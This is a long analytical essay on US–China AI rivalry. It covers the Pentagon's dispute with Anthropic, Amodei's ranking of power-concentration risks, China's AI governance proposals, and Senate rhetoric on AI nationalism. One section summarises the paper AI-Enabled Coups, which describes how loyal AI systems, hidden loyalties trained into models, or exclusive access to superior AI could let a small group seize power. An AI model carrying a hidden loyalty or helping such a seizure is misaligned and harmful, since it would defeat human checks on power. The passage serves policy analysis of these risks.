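On 20 November Michael was still telling CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks", and he complained that its terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions would be much wider than the two that Lin found in the record.

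### Evidence against the value-based argument

The transmission premise assumes that American leadership would put AI under democratic rules. In this dispute, the government asked to be limited only by existing law, which covers little of what AI makes possible, and tried to ruin a company that wanted further limits. By Anthropic's estimate, Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Scientific American reported that a senior official had already said the government would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price". Trade associations of government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

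Hegseth also had a democratic argument, which was that Americans elect a president, not Amodei, to command their armed forces. This is a good reason for a company not to control military operations, but it doesn't oblige a company to sell its product for every purpose. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both men said they were defending American or democratic values, so appealing to those values could not settle who should prevail.

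The appeals court's ruling also affects the values encoded in models. If teaching a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier because of its model's values, even when the supplier is open about them. This power to exclude suppliers is still much milder than China's Article 4, which controls what a company may offer to the public. Hegseth's original ban came closer to Article 4 because it also covered contractors' private business, but Lin struck it down.

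The Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits are firm, the government accepted much of what it punished Anthropic for requesting. Amodei thought they weren't, and called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal post that leaked in March. In an apology that Anthropic then published, he said he had written the post within hours of the ban.

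### Evidence for it

Anthropic refused in public, sued the government on 9 March and obtained an order suspending the bans 17 days later. Officials showed the company Michael's memo only after it sued, and Anthropic showed the court his email about being close to a deal. Groups that rarely agree, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, backed the company in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Anthropic survived the dispute. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

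The listing also means that Anthropic had a commercial reason to care about its reputation. A public refusal may have pleased some customers and employees even as it lost the company military work. The refusal could still have been sincere, but a company with weaker finances or less public support might have given in.

These freedoms protected Anthropic better than they protect the people it worried could be surveilled. The two courts decided whether the government could punish a company for restricting how its AI is used, but not whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance. The Pentagon can still buy AI from a company that sets fewer restrictions.

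Judges also tend to defer to the government in wartime. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the ban while it heard the case. The court weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the military "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. If rivalry with China becomes more dangerous, American courts may do less to check the military's use of AI when that use is growing fastest.

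### What a Chinese company could do

A Chinese developer in Anthropic's position would have far fewer options. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Chinese companies can sue government agencies, and sometimes win, but they can't sue over acts of state in national defence, and the courts answer to the CCP. A company could still delay, claim technical difficulties or object in private. Outsiders would probably never hear of it, so the absence of known refusals doesn't prove that Chinese companies never resist.

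Public criticism is riskier in China. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had halted a share sale by his payments company, Ant Group, that would have been the largest in history. The regulators had genuine concerns about Ant's lending, but many Chinese executives took the timing as a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic, by contrast, completed a record share sale while it was still suing the Pentagon.

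Even a Chinese company can get a hearing in Washington that it could not get in Beijing. Lin's order cites a 2026 case in which the D.C. appeals court found procedural errors in the government's designation of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The court sent the matter back but left the designation in place.

The dispute therefore shows a large difference between the two systems in how a company can respond to pressure. That difference would matter less if American companies stopped resisting.

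### Amodei's concession about democracies

A month before the deadline, Amodei had described much of this danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which ranks the actors most likely to use AI to seize or entrench power. The CCP comes first because it combines strong AI with autocratic rule and a surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, and other autocracies with large data centres come third. AI companies are fourth because they control the models and could influence millions of users.

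Amodei ranks democracies so high because AI could let an elected government carry out its orders without needing many people, as it could for the dictators in Anthropic's 2028 paper. The government could then bypass the safeguards that stop it from turning its army or intelligence services on its own citizens. He adds that some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, which he does not name.

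He proposes five defences:

1. Refuse to sell China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres.
2. Give democracies AI for their defence and intelligence work.
3. Set firm limits on what democratic governments may do with AI at home.
4. Use those limits to build an international taboo against the worst abuses.
5. Watch AI companies closely, along with their ties to government.

Amodei writes that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". That rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow autonomous weapons under strict controls, possibly with oversight from Congress or the courts, because he fears that a handful of people could otherwise command an army of drones. The government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the constitution, and AI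 could search the recordings for signs of disloyalty. Amodei would support new legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

The first two defences strengthen the actor he ranks second, so they are safe only if the limits in the third work. The government has already adopted much of the first two, but it refused to accept such limits even as a contract clause. A law imposing them would need the signature of a president who called the company behind that clause a danger to national security. Without the limits, the plan gives the United States more power over its own citizens as well as over China.

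The fourth defence affects cooperation more directly. Amodei suggests that the worst uses of AI surveillance should count as crimes against humanity, and considers a stronger view, that autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once AI is powerful enough. Beijing would not negotiate on the basis of that stronger view. It could also easily answer the proposal on surveillance by pointing out that the Pentagon had refused to promise its own supplier that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance. Amodei says he is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception for biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". An agreement on that danger would not require either government to approve of how the other rules.

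### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines Amodei's fear more closely. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal has often stopped one. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle. A leader could replace people with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust. An army might then buy AI that would obey a company executive or a foreign state during a coup. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design or hacking.

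The first danger supports Anthropic's side, because a military AI that carries out every order its commander calls lawful would remove one of the checks that human soldiers provide. The second gives some support to the Pentagon. Michael had little evidence against Anthropic, but a government is right to worry that a supplier might hide something in a model that runs its weapons. Giving either side complete control would leave one of these dangers in place. Davidson and his co-authors propose that outside experts audit models for hidden loyalties, and that companies and governments agree on rules to stop AI from helping anyone seize power.

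The third danger grows with the American lead. If the United States is only slightly ahead, a group that seizes its best AI still faces capable rivals abroad and perhaps other American companies with similar models. A two-year lead held by one company or one secret government project would give such a group much more power.

In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, an American-led future was worth 100 and a China-led one 60, and racing with China came out slightly ahead of not racing. If American leadership has some chance of ending in a seizure of power that also reduces the future's value to 60, racing loses its advantage once that chance reaches about one in six. Holding China back without added danger remains worthwhile as long as American leadership is better at all, so doubts about American democracy count against a crash programme well before they count against chip controls.

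### Present institutions, future ones or ideals

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has experts rate each country's elections, courts, civil liberties and limits on executive power. Its 2026 report, which covers 2025, moved the United States from the top category, liberal democracy, to the next, electoral democracy. China remained in the lowest, closed autocracy. The ratings depend on experts' judgement, so people can reasonably dispute how far the United States has fallen, but the wide gap that remains between the two countries is hard to dispute. The Anthropic case fits both the decline and the gap, because the government punished a company for its views, according to one court, but the company was able to challenge the government in court.

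The value-based argument is still fairly strong as a claim about present institutions, because American citizens and companies can resist their government in ways that Chinese ones cannot. But few people want a lead in AI just for the sake of the next two years. Amodei's main fear is that AI will make someone's power permanent. For that danger, the present strength of American courts, elections and companies matters less than whether they can still restrain the government when it no longer needs many people to carry out its orders. The dispute suggests that these institutions could come under strain quite early, over models much weaker than those he expects.

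A country's professed ideals are a poor reason on their own to trust whoever is in charge. An advocate could point out that the United States professes liberty, but China's official core values include democracy and freedom too. Ideals help when citizens and judges use them against the government, as Lin did with the First Amendment.

The remaining argument is a prediction about future American institutions, and its accuracy depends partly on what Americans do now. Congress could ban AI-driven mass surveillance at home and require several people's consent before an autonomous weapon is used, without needing China's agreement. The three policies in Anthropic's 2028 paper would lengthen the American lead but would not limit what the government may do with it.

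## China's case for AI without ideological blocs

Altman and Amodei treat China's form of government as a reason to keep the country behind in AI. The Chinese government replies that a country's political system should not affect whether it may develop AI or help write the rules for the technology. This position serves China's interests, but it is also a moral claim about how states should treat each other, so it has to meet the same standards as the American argument.

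### Three proposals and their status

The basic text is the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a statement of principles from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 added 13 groups of projects, from data centres and technical standards to safety testing. That month, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

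| Proposal | What it is | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative (October 2023) | Principles | Binds nobody, but China still cites it as the basis of its policy |
| Action plan (July 2025) | List of joint projects | Binds nobody |
| WAICO (proposed July 2025) | Intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai | 38 signatories; China has ratified the agreement and Russia has accepted it |

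Representatives of 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China was the first country to do so. Russia accepted it on 18 November, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says it takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting it, so one date may have been mistaken for the other.

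SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members of WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as well as Russia, Iran and Belarus, so not all of its members are autocracies. The list includes no EU or G7 country. WAICO's priorities are to train people and spread technology in developing countries, to match suppliers of AI with buyers, and to support the United Nations. Testing frontier models is not among them, so WAICO will probably do little about the dangers that Tegmark fears.

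### The objection to ideological lines

The Initiative opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to stop other countries from developing AI. It says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or "social system", an official Chinese term that covers the form of government. This principle would rule out both Amodei's coalition of democracies and a coalition of one-party states. The Initiative doesn't claim that one-party rule is better than democracy.

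China supports this claim by appealing to sovereignty. Its Initiative calls for companies to obey local law wherever they supply AI, and rejects using AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social system. Amodei later hoped to supply AI services that autocracies could not block, which comes very close to the interference the Initiative rejects. Beijing sees such services as an attack on a state, though a Chinese dissident might see them as help against an unelected government.

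China also appeals to development. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI", promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and offered 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather-warning system. Eight days earlier, a foreign ministry spokeswoman had presented the open models DeepSeek and Qwen as a benefit to poorer countries (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on July 9, 2026*, 2026). A government that can't afford frontier AI may care more about such offers than about which great power leads. Anthropic's 2028 paper proposes selling these countries American AI but offers them little say in the rules.

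China wants the United Nations to be the "main channel" for international AI rules. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) welcomed the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. The day before, Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. The UN suits China well because every state has one vote in the General Assembly, where China has the support of many developing countries, and China has a veto in the Security Council.

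UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised the Initiative in a speech in Shanghai as a sign of "Chinese commitment and leadership", according to a United Nations transcript. *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes him as "fully" endorsing the propositions in Xi's speech, but this is Beijing's summary of a private meeting.

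China proposed WAICO, which is not a UN body, and it hosts the organization and keeps its founding treaty. SESEC asks whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards, since most members have little AI capability of their own. If Drexel is right that designing workable rules brings influence, WAICO gives China a chance to gain it.

### A value-based argument of its own

Beijing is arguing from values when it claims that a world in which states share AI as equals is better than one in which a bloc leads. If it were arguing purely from interest, it would say only that American controls hurt China. Xi wants "humanity's common values" to shape AI, and the Initiative lists democracy and freedom among them.

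One test of Beijing's sincerity is whether it would object as strongly to a Chinese monopoly on AI as to an American one. Its 2017 development plan gives some reason to doubt that it would, since the plan aims to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Beijing's supporters also sometimes divide countries into camps. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes "two divergent paths", one led by China through WAICO and the other led by the United States through export controls.

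A deeper problem is that the Initiative treats states, rather than people, as equals. If every government has the same right to use AI, a government that uses it against a minority has that right too. The American argument starts instead from the people who live under a government. Even someone who accepts everything the Initiative says about small countries could conclude that it offers almost nothing to a prisoner in Xinjiang.

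### Holding China to the same tests

The Initiative does make some promises to individuals, including a rejection of discrimination by ethnicity or belief in data collection and algorithm design. In Xinjiang, according to a 2019 Human Rights Watch investigation, police used an app that flagged people for investigation if they avoided their front door or used too much electricity. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups there might amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing says it was fighting terrorism and extremism. But surveillance aimed at whole ethnic groups breaks China's own rule against discrimination, so one can criticize it without appealing to American values.

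The United States has failed this test as well. In *AI Cold War with China?*, Xue and Guo point to the surveillance of American Muslims after the September 2001 attacks, but add that Americans can protest against such programmes. That freedom didn't prevent the abuse, but it helped expose it, and the abuse did not include mass detention on the scale seen in Xinjiang.

Censorship is harder to judge by the Initiative's text. China's content rules push models towards the official line, while the Initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or spread disinformation. But that objection appears in a passage about respecting other countries' sovereignty, so Beijing could reply that it covers only foreign interference. That reading would make China's position consistent, but it is a weak defence because it would allow a government to mislead its own citizens.

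Exports of surveillance systems fit the sovereignty principle for a similar reason, since the buyers are mostly governments that want the equipment. In a 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies in 63 countries and from American companies in 32. When a buyer uses the equipment to crush opposition, a Chinese sale conflicts with the Initiative's promise to put people first, and an American sale to such a buyer is no better.

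China's clearest interest is in ending the chip controls. Xi announced the Initiative the day after Washington tightened them, and it opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* interprets his 2026 speech, in which he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", as a rebuke over American curbs on technology sharing. But China seems willing to use coercive supply-chain measures itself. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export licensing rules for rare earths, metals that chipmakers need, and suspended them the next month after a truce with Trump.

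That interest doesn't refute Beijing's case, and it may even help in a negotiation, because Washington can trade away part of a chip rule.

### Whether China is racing for superhuman AI

Tegmark's critics pointed out that whether to race depends partly on what China wants. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of a US–China race to superintelligence is largely Western, and that there is little evidence that China's leaders have joined such a race. He thought it plausible that whoever led in AI could at some point make their advantage permanent, but doubted that Beijing was pursuing this (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

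American officials have been more open than Chinese officials about racing to lead in AI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. No published Chinese plan includes a similar programme.

Older policy documents show a similar contrast. Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, used word counts and close reading to compare 16 American documents with four national and 28 local Chinese ones. The NSCAI's full report mentions China 205 times. Only one of the national Chinese documents mentions America, eight times and mostly in discussing technical standards. Two local plans mention it only in references to a medical centre in Cleveland and a university in Utah. The Chinese plans concentrate on innovation and practical applications, and the local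 ones copy much of their text from a national plan.

These counts show how the two governments talk, but they are weak evidence of what either intends. The NSCAI wrote about national security, while most of the Chinese documents are industrial plans, where there would be less reason to name a rival. Hine and Floridi point out that the 2017 plan's goal of making China the "primary" centre of innovation means overtaking the United States, even though the plan doesn't say so. They add that China may not want to be the only leader, whereas the United States seems to.

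Their comparison is also awkward for the American side. Documents from Trump's first administration used the phrase "American values" inconsistently. A 2019 executive order seemed to treat privacy as separate from those values, but a 2020 report included it among them. Some documents seemed to count American leadership itself as one of the values. If so, the argument is circular, because one reason for America to lead would be to uphold American leadership. The Biden administration gave a clearer list, which included human rights and the rule of law, while presenting AI more openly as a contest of values with China.

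Since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote, the evidence about Chinese companies has changed more than the evidence about the Chinese state. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. The news report they cite says only that AGI was Alibaba's main objective, but the company's chief executive, Eddie Wu, did name superintelligence as the final goal in September 2025. DeepSeek's founder has long said that he is trying to build AGI. So at least some Chinese laboratories have the same goals as the leading American ones.

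China's government still talks mostly about using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to have smart devices and AI agents in 90% of their potential uses by 2030. In his 2026 speech, Xi praised smart factories and household devices and warned about loss of control, but never mentioned AGI or superintelligence. When the US and China agreed to hold talks that September, Washington called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese spokesman spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

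Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim still looks right about China's declared state policy, but it no longer describes the whole Chinese industry, and may never have. A secret state programme remains possible, but it would need a great many chips, which China is short of.

The chip shortage makes China's apparent restraint hard to interpret. If Beijing isn't racing because it lacks the chips, looser export controls might start a race, as Anthropic would expect. If it isn't racing because it would rather use AI in factories and hospitals than build superintelligence, tighter controls might persuade it that it has underestimated the importance of superintelligence. Spreading its scarce chips across many industries would fit the second explanation, while giving most of them to one or two laboratories would look much more like a race.

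If Katzke and Futerman are right about how bad a race would be, the United States needs only a little trust in China to hold back from racing. The public evidence seems to support that much trust, but only if Beijing would also restrain companies such as Alibaba. Its treatment of Alibaba's co-founder, Jack Ma, showed that it has the power to do so, but it is unclear whether it would use that power against its own best laboratories.

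### Judging a political system without assuming its rival's standards

Americans and Chinese officials can each make their own political system look better by choosing the standard for comparing them. An American who says democracy is better because citizens can remove their leaders assumes that choosing leaders matters a great deal, while a Chinese official who points to decades of growth and public order assumes that those matter more.

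One fair method is to judge each government by the promises it has made. China joined the UN convention against racial discrimination in 1981, so critics can condemn ethnic surveillance in Xinjiang without applying a foreign standard. But a tyrant who promised nothing would pass this test, so it can't show which of two systems is better.

Universal human rights go further, because they protect a person whatever the local government has promised. They are also less purely Western than Beijing sometimes implies. The Chinese philosopher P. C. Chang helped draft the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and no state voted against it, though eight abstained. Beijing accepts the language of rights but disputes which rights should take priority. Foreign Minister Wang Yi wants the "rectification of global human rights governance", with a prominent place for the right to development, according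 to Mehr News' *China announces actions to further improve global governance*.

This argument has some merit, since free speech is worth less to someone who is starving. At most, though, it justifies spending on food before courts. Detaining people for their religion does nothing to relieve hunger, so the argument cannot justify it.

Value pluralism holds that there are several real goods, such as liberty, security and community, and that no single scale ranks them, so reasonable societies may balance them differently. Relativism, by contrast, makes right and wrong depend entirely on the culture. Hine and Floridi adopt a form of pluralism in which some values are desirable everywhere and others are open to each culture's interpretation. On such a view, a country might reasonably accept more street cameras than Americans would, but using them to round up a minority would be wrong in any country.

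Xi also supports diversity, with his image of a "garden of civilizations", but he doesn't explain who may speak for a civilisation. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong warned in 2020 that cultural differences can become excuses. A government can say that its culture has no concept of a value such as privacy, or that it prizes something that conflicts with that value, such as a strong state. Wong also criticised human rights advocates for neglecting real cultural differences, so he was not recommending that anyone simply impose a Western list of values.

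His warning suggests checking whether people inside the culture may openly disagree with the official account of it. In mainland China they often can't, so outsiders have little way of knowing how many would endorse it. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage and is a democracy, so Chinese culture doesn't require one-party rule.

John Rawls took a middle position in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), arguing that liberal countries should tolerate what he called decent hierarchical peoples, which may have no competitive elections. To qualify, a country must not be aggressive, must respect basic human rights, and must have a system for consulting its people in which they can dissent and officials respond seriously. The basic rights on his list include freedom from slavery and forced labour, and enough liberty of conscience to protect religion, but not a right to vote.

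China would struggle to meet these conditions because of its conduct in Xinjiang and its treatment of dissent, but one-party rule would not automatically disqualify it. Rawls also thought liberal governments should not offer other peoples subsidies as a reward for becoming more liberal. Amodei's plan to share AI's benefits with countries that help promote democracy comes close to offering such a reward. Some liberal critics say Rawls concedes too much by giving peoples a standing that should belong to the individuals within them.

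Even so, his approach improves the value premise. It lets an American object to world leadership in AI by a government that detains people for their faith, without assuming that every country needs American elections. The same standard would count against an American government that did this. Beijing could also answer this narrower objection by changing its conduct, without giving up power.

### Agreeing on a practice without agreeing on the reasons

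Safety cooperation may not require agreement about political systems. In a 2020 paper on cross-cultural cooperation, Ó hÉigeartaigh and four co-authors, some of them Chinese, argued that states can sometimes agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The philosopher Jacques Maritain had earlier reported that people of opposed ideologies agreed on a list of human rights, provided that nobody asked them why. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors also thought that misunderstanding blocked cooperation between East Asia and the West more than many people suppose.

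People with different political values can support the same rule against AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed several red lines for AI, including one, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design such weapons. An American might support this rule because everyone has a right to life, and a CCP official because a plague would threaten the party's hold on power. Both could run the same tests on a new model and hold it back if it gave useful help with a pathogen.

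The same reasoning applies to loss of control of AI, which neither government wants, as Tegmark argued. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent listed uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible subjects for the US–China talks, according to Yeni Şafak.

*Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, also recommends cooperating in particular domains before agreeing on broad principles. It draws on 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. China belongs to neither the OECD nor NATO, so their documents can't show much about what Beijing would accept. Better evidence comes from 2024, when China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the UN and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI skills. Neither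 resolution was binding, so both countries could support them without taking on legal obligations.

This approach fails when countries agree on a sentence but disagree about what it means. The Initiative calls on countries to stop the misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces" and criminals, and most Americans would agree. But Beijing has used the words terrorism and extremism to justify its campaign in Xinjiang, and it might ask for help against people whom Americans regard as peaceful dissidents. Negotiators would have to confront the reasons they had left out as soon as someone had to apply the rule. A rule about what a model can do, such as design a pathogen, is less likely to cause this kind of dispute than a rule about who its user is.

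It also fails when the parties' reasons no longer support the same policy. A government that opposes AI-designed weapons only because terrorists might get them has no reason to give up its own weapons programme. For some practices, there is no version that both countries would accept. The United States could not join China in treating a model's criticism of the CCP as a safety failure, and China would not sign a ban on the surveillance that its security services rely on.

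The Initiative calls for AI technology to be made public under open-source terms so that poorer countries can use it, but anyone with an open-weight model can modify it to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The action plan asks for safety guidelines for open-source developers and mutual recognition of safety assessments, but doesn't specify which models would be too dangerous to release. China and the United States would have to agree on which models those are before a shared rule on weapons could work, and China's wish to spread AI widely gives it a reason to allow riskier releases than Washington would.

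## US Senate hearings and public opinion

Any binding agreement on AI between the United States and China would need political support in the United States. A treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and senators answer to voters. If the value-based argument makes senators or voters less willing to work with China, it could block an agreement that negotiators on both sides wanted. There is plenty of evidence about who makes the argument in Washington, but much less about whether it changes people's views.

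### "AI nationalism" in the Senate

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She listed the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of their testimony by theme. Three themes stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and what she calls "AI nationalism".

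By AI nationalism she means the belief that American AI companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. She argues that this belief makes strict regulation look un-American. Her examples include:

- Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, who worried that China's AI would reinforce the CCP's values and wanted AI that "reinforces and strengthens open markets, open societies, and democracy".
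- Rijul Gupta, head of the company Deep Media, who warned against China's "state-driven" regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven tradition.
- William Dally of Nvidia, who asked senators to balance security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead".
- Christina Montgomery of IBM, who wanted "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI, so that Congress would not hinder innovation.

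Coons argues from political values but doesn't ask for lighter rules. Dally argues from interests, and Montgomery doesn't mention China in the words quoted. Only Gupta clearly uses a rival's political system as a reason for light regulation, though he also said that "something needs to be done".

Leach also says that senators began linking American values to unrestricted AI after industry witnesses had done so. Her quotations don't establish that order. Coons spoke at the first hearing and Gupta at the fifth, 11 months later, and the NSCAI had already made the value-based argument to Congress in 2021. Senators may have believed it before any of these witnesses spoke.

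Leach appears from her paper to have done the coding alone. She doesn't count how often each theme came up, so the study shows that senators heard such arguments but not how common they were. According to her list, 13 of the 21 witnesses had current or past ties to the technology industry. But several of them, including the former OpenAI employee William Saunders, had come to criticise the industry. None of the passages she quotes is about cooperating with China.

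The subcommittee's leaders still supported regulation after hearing about the race with China. In September 2023 its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a licence, as Altman had suggested at the first hearing. Their plan, which Congress did not pass, also included export controls against China, so they saw no conflict between confronting China and regulating American companies.

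### From rivalry to deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. For deregulation to help, rules would have to slow developers substantially, removing them would have to create a lasting lead, and that lead would have to add more to national security than the missing oversight took away.

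He rejects all three assumptions. For example, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that a few months of extra speed can't produce a lasting lead. That is a good objection to giving up permanent safeguards, although a legislator could see the shrinking gap as a reason to hurry.

Abiri's examples connect the value-based argument to deregulation more directly than Leach's do. In a March 2025 filing, OpenAI told the Trump administration that it wanted American-led AI to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" and warned that state AI laws could damage American competitiveness and security. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations".

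People who make this argument can also support regulation. Abiri quotes Amodei's testimony at the second "Oversight of AI" hearing that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Abiri thinks this framing encourages acceleration. But Amodei also asked Congress for a system for testing and auditing powerful models, so he was opposing a pause, not regulation in general.

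The clearest test of the race argument in Congress was a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. Its supporters said that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The House passed a bill containing the moratorium in May, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Many senators had other concerns, such as child safety and states' rights, so the vote doesn't show that they rejected the race argument, only that the argument was not enough by itself to pass an unpopular policy.

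Abiri finds a weaker version of the same pattern in China. The 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required all services to obtain a licence. The government dropped that requirement from the final version but kept the rules on political content. Abiri concedes that the evidence about the government's reasons is circumstantial, because China holds no open hearings on such decisions.

### How companies promoted the race

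Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives a longer history of lobbying. It cites a New Yorker report that Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

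Defence contractors had similar success with warnings about China. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War."

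Other companies used the race to fight regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. The next year the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

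Companies also use the same premise to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says America must beat China by denying it advanced chips, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each policy suits the company that proposes it. "We must beat China" is therefore a poor guide to policy, and a legislator who hears it should ask how the proposal would affect the race.

This history shows who benefits from the argument and when they use it, but not whether they believe it. Someone who sincerely fears the CCP would also ask for government money and looser rules if they thought these would help America win. People can also come to believe what benefits them. Private documents would be better evidence, as would cases in which a company made the argument against its own interest. The 2017 story comes closest, but it depends on one official's opinion. Transformer accepts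 that some advocates are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links to Anthropic and funded research groups that influenced the Biden administration's chip policy.

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a Capitol Hill event with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives attacked him for it, and the head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, said that lawmakers like Sanders were falling for Chinese propaganda. Bessent wrote that the real danger was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The idea of an AI race with China had made it politically riskier for a senator to support cooperation, but the week after the event The Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official AI talks, with Bessent leading the American side.

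American rhetoric about an AI race may also weaken advocates of safety in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. That is one person's account, but such rhetoric could plausibly reduce China's interest in safety cooperation in this way.

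### An experiment from 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested the effect of an argument by showing it to only some of the 2,000 American adults whom the polling firm YouGov surveyed in June 2018. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

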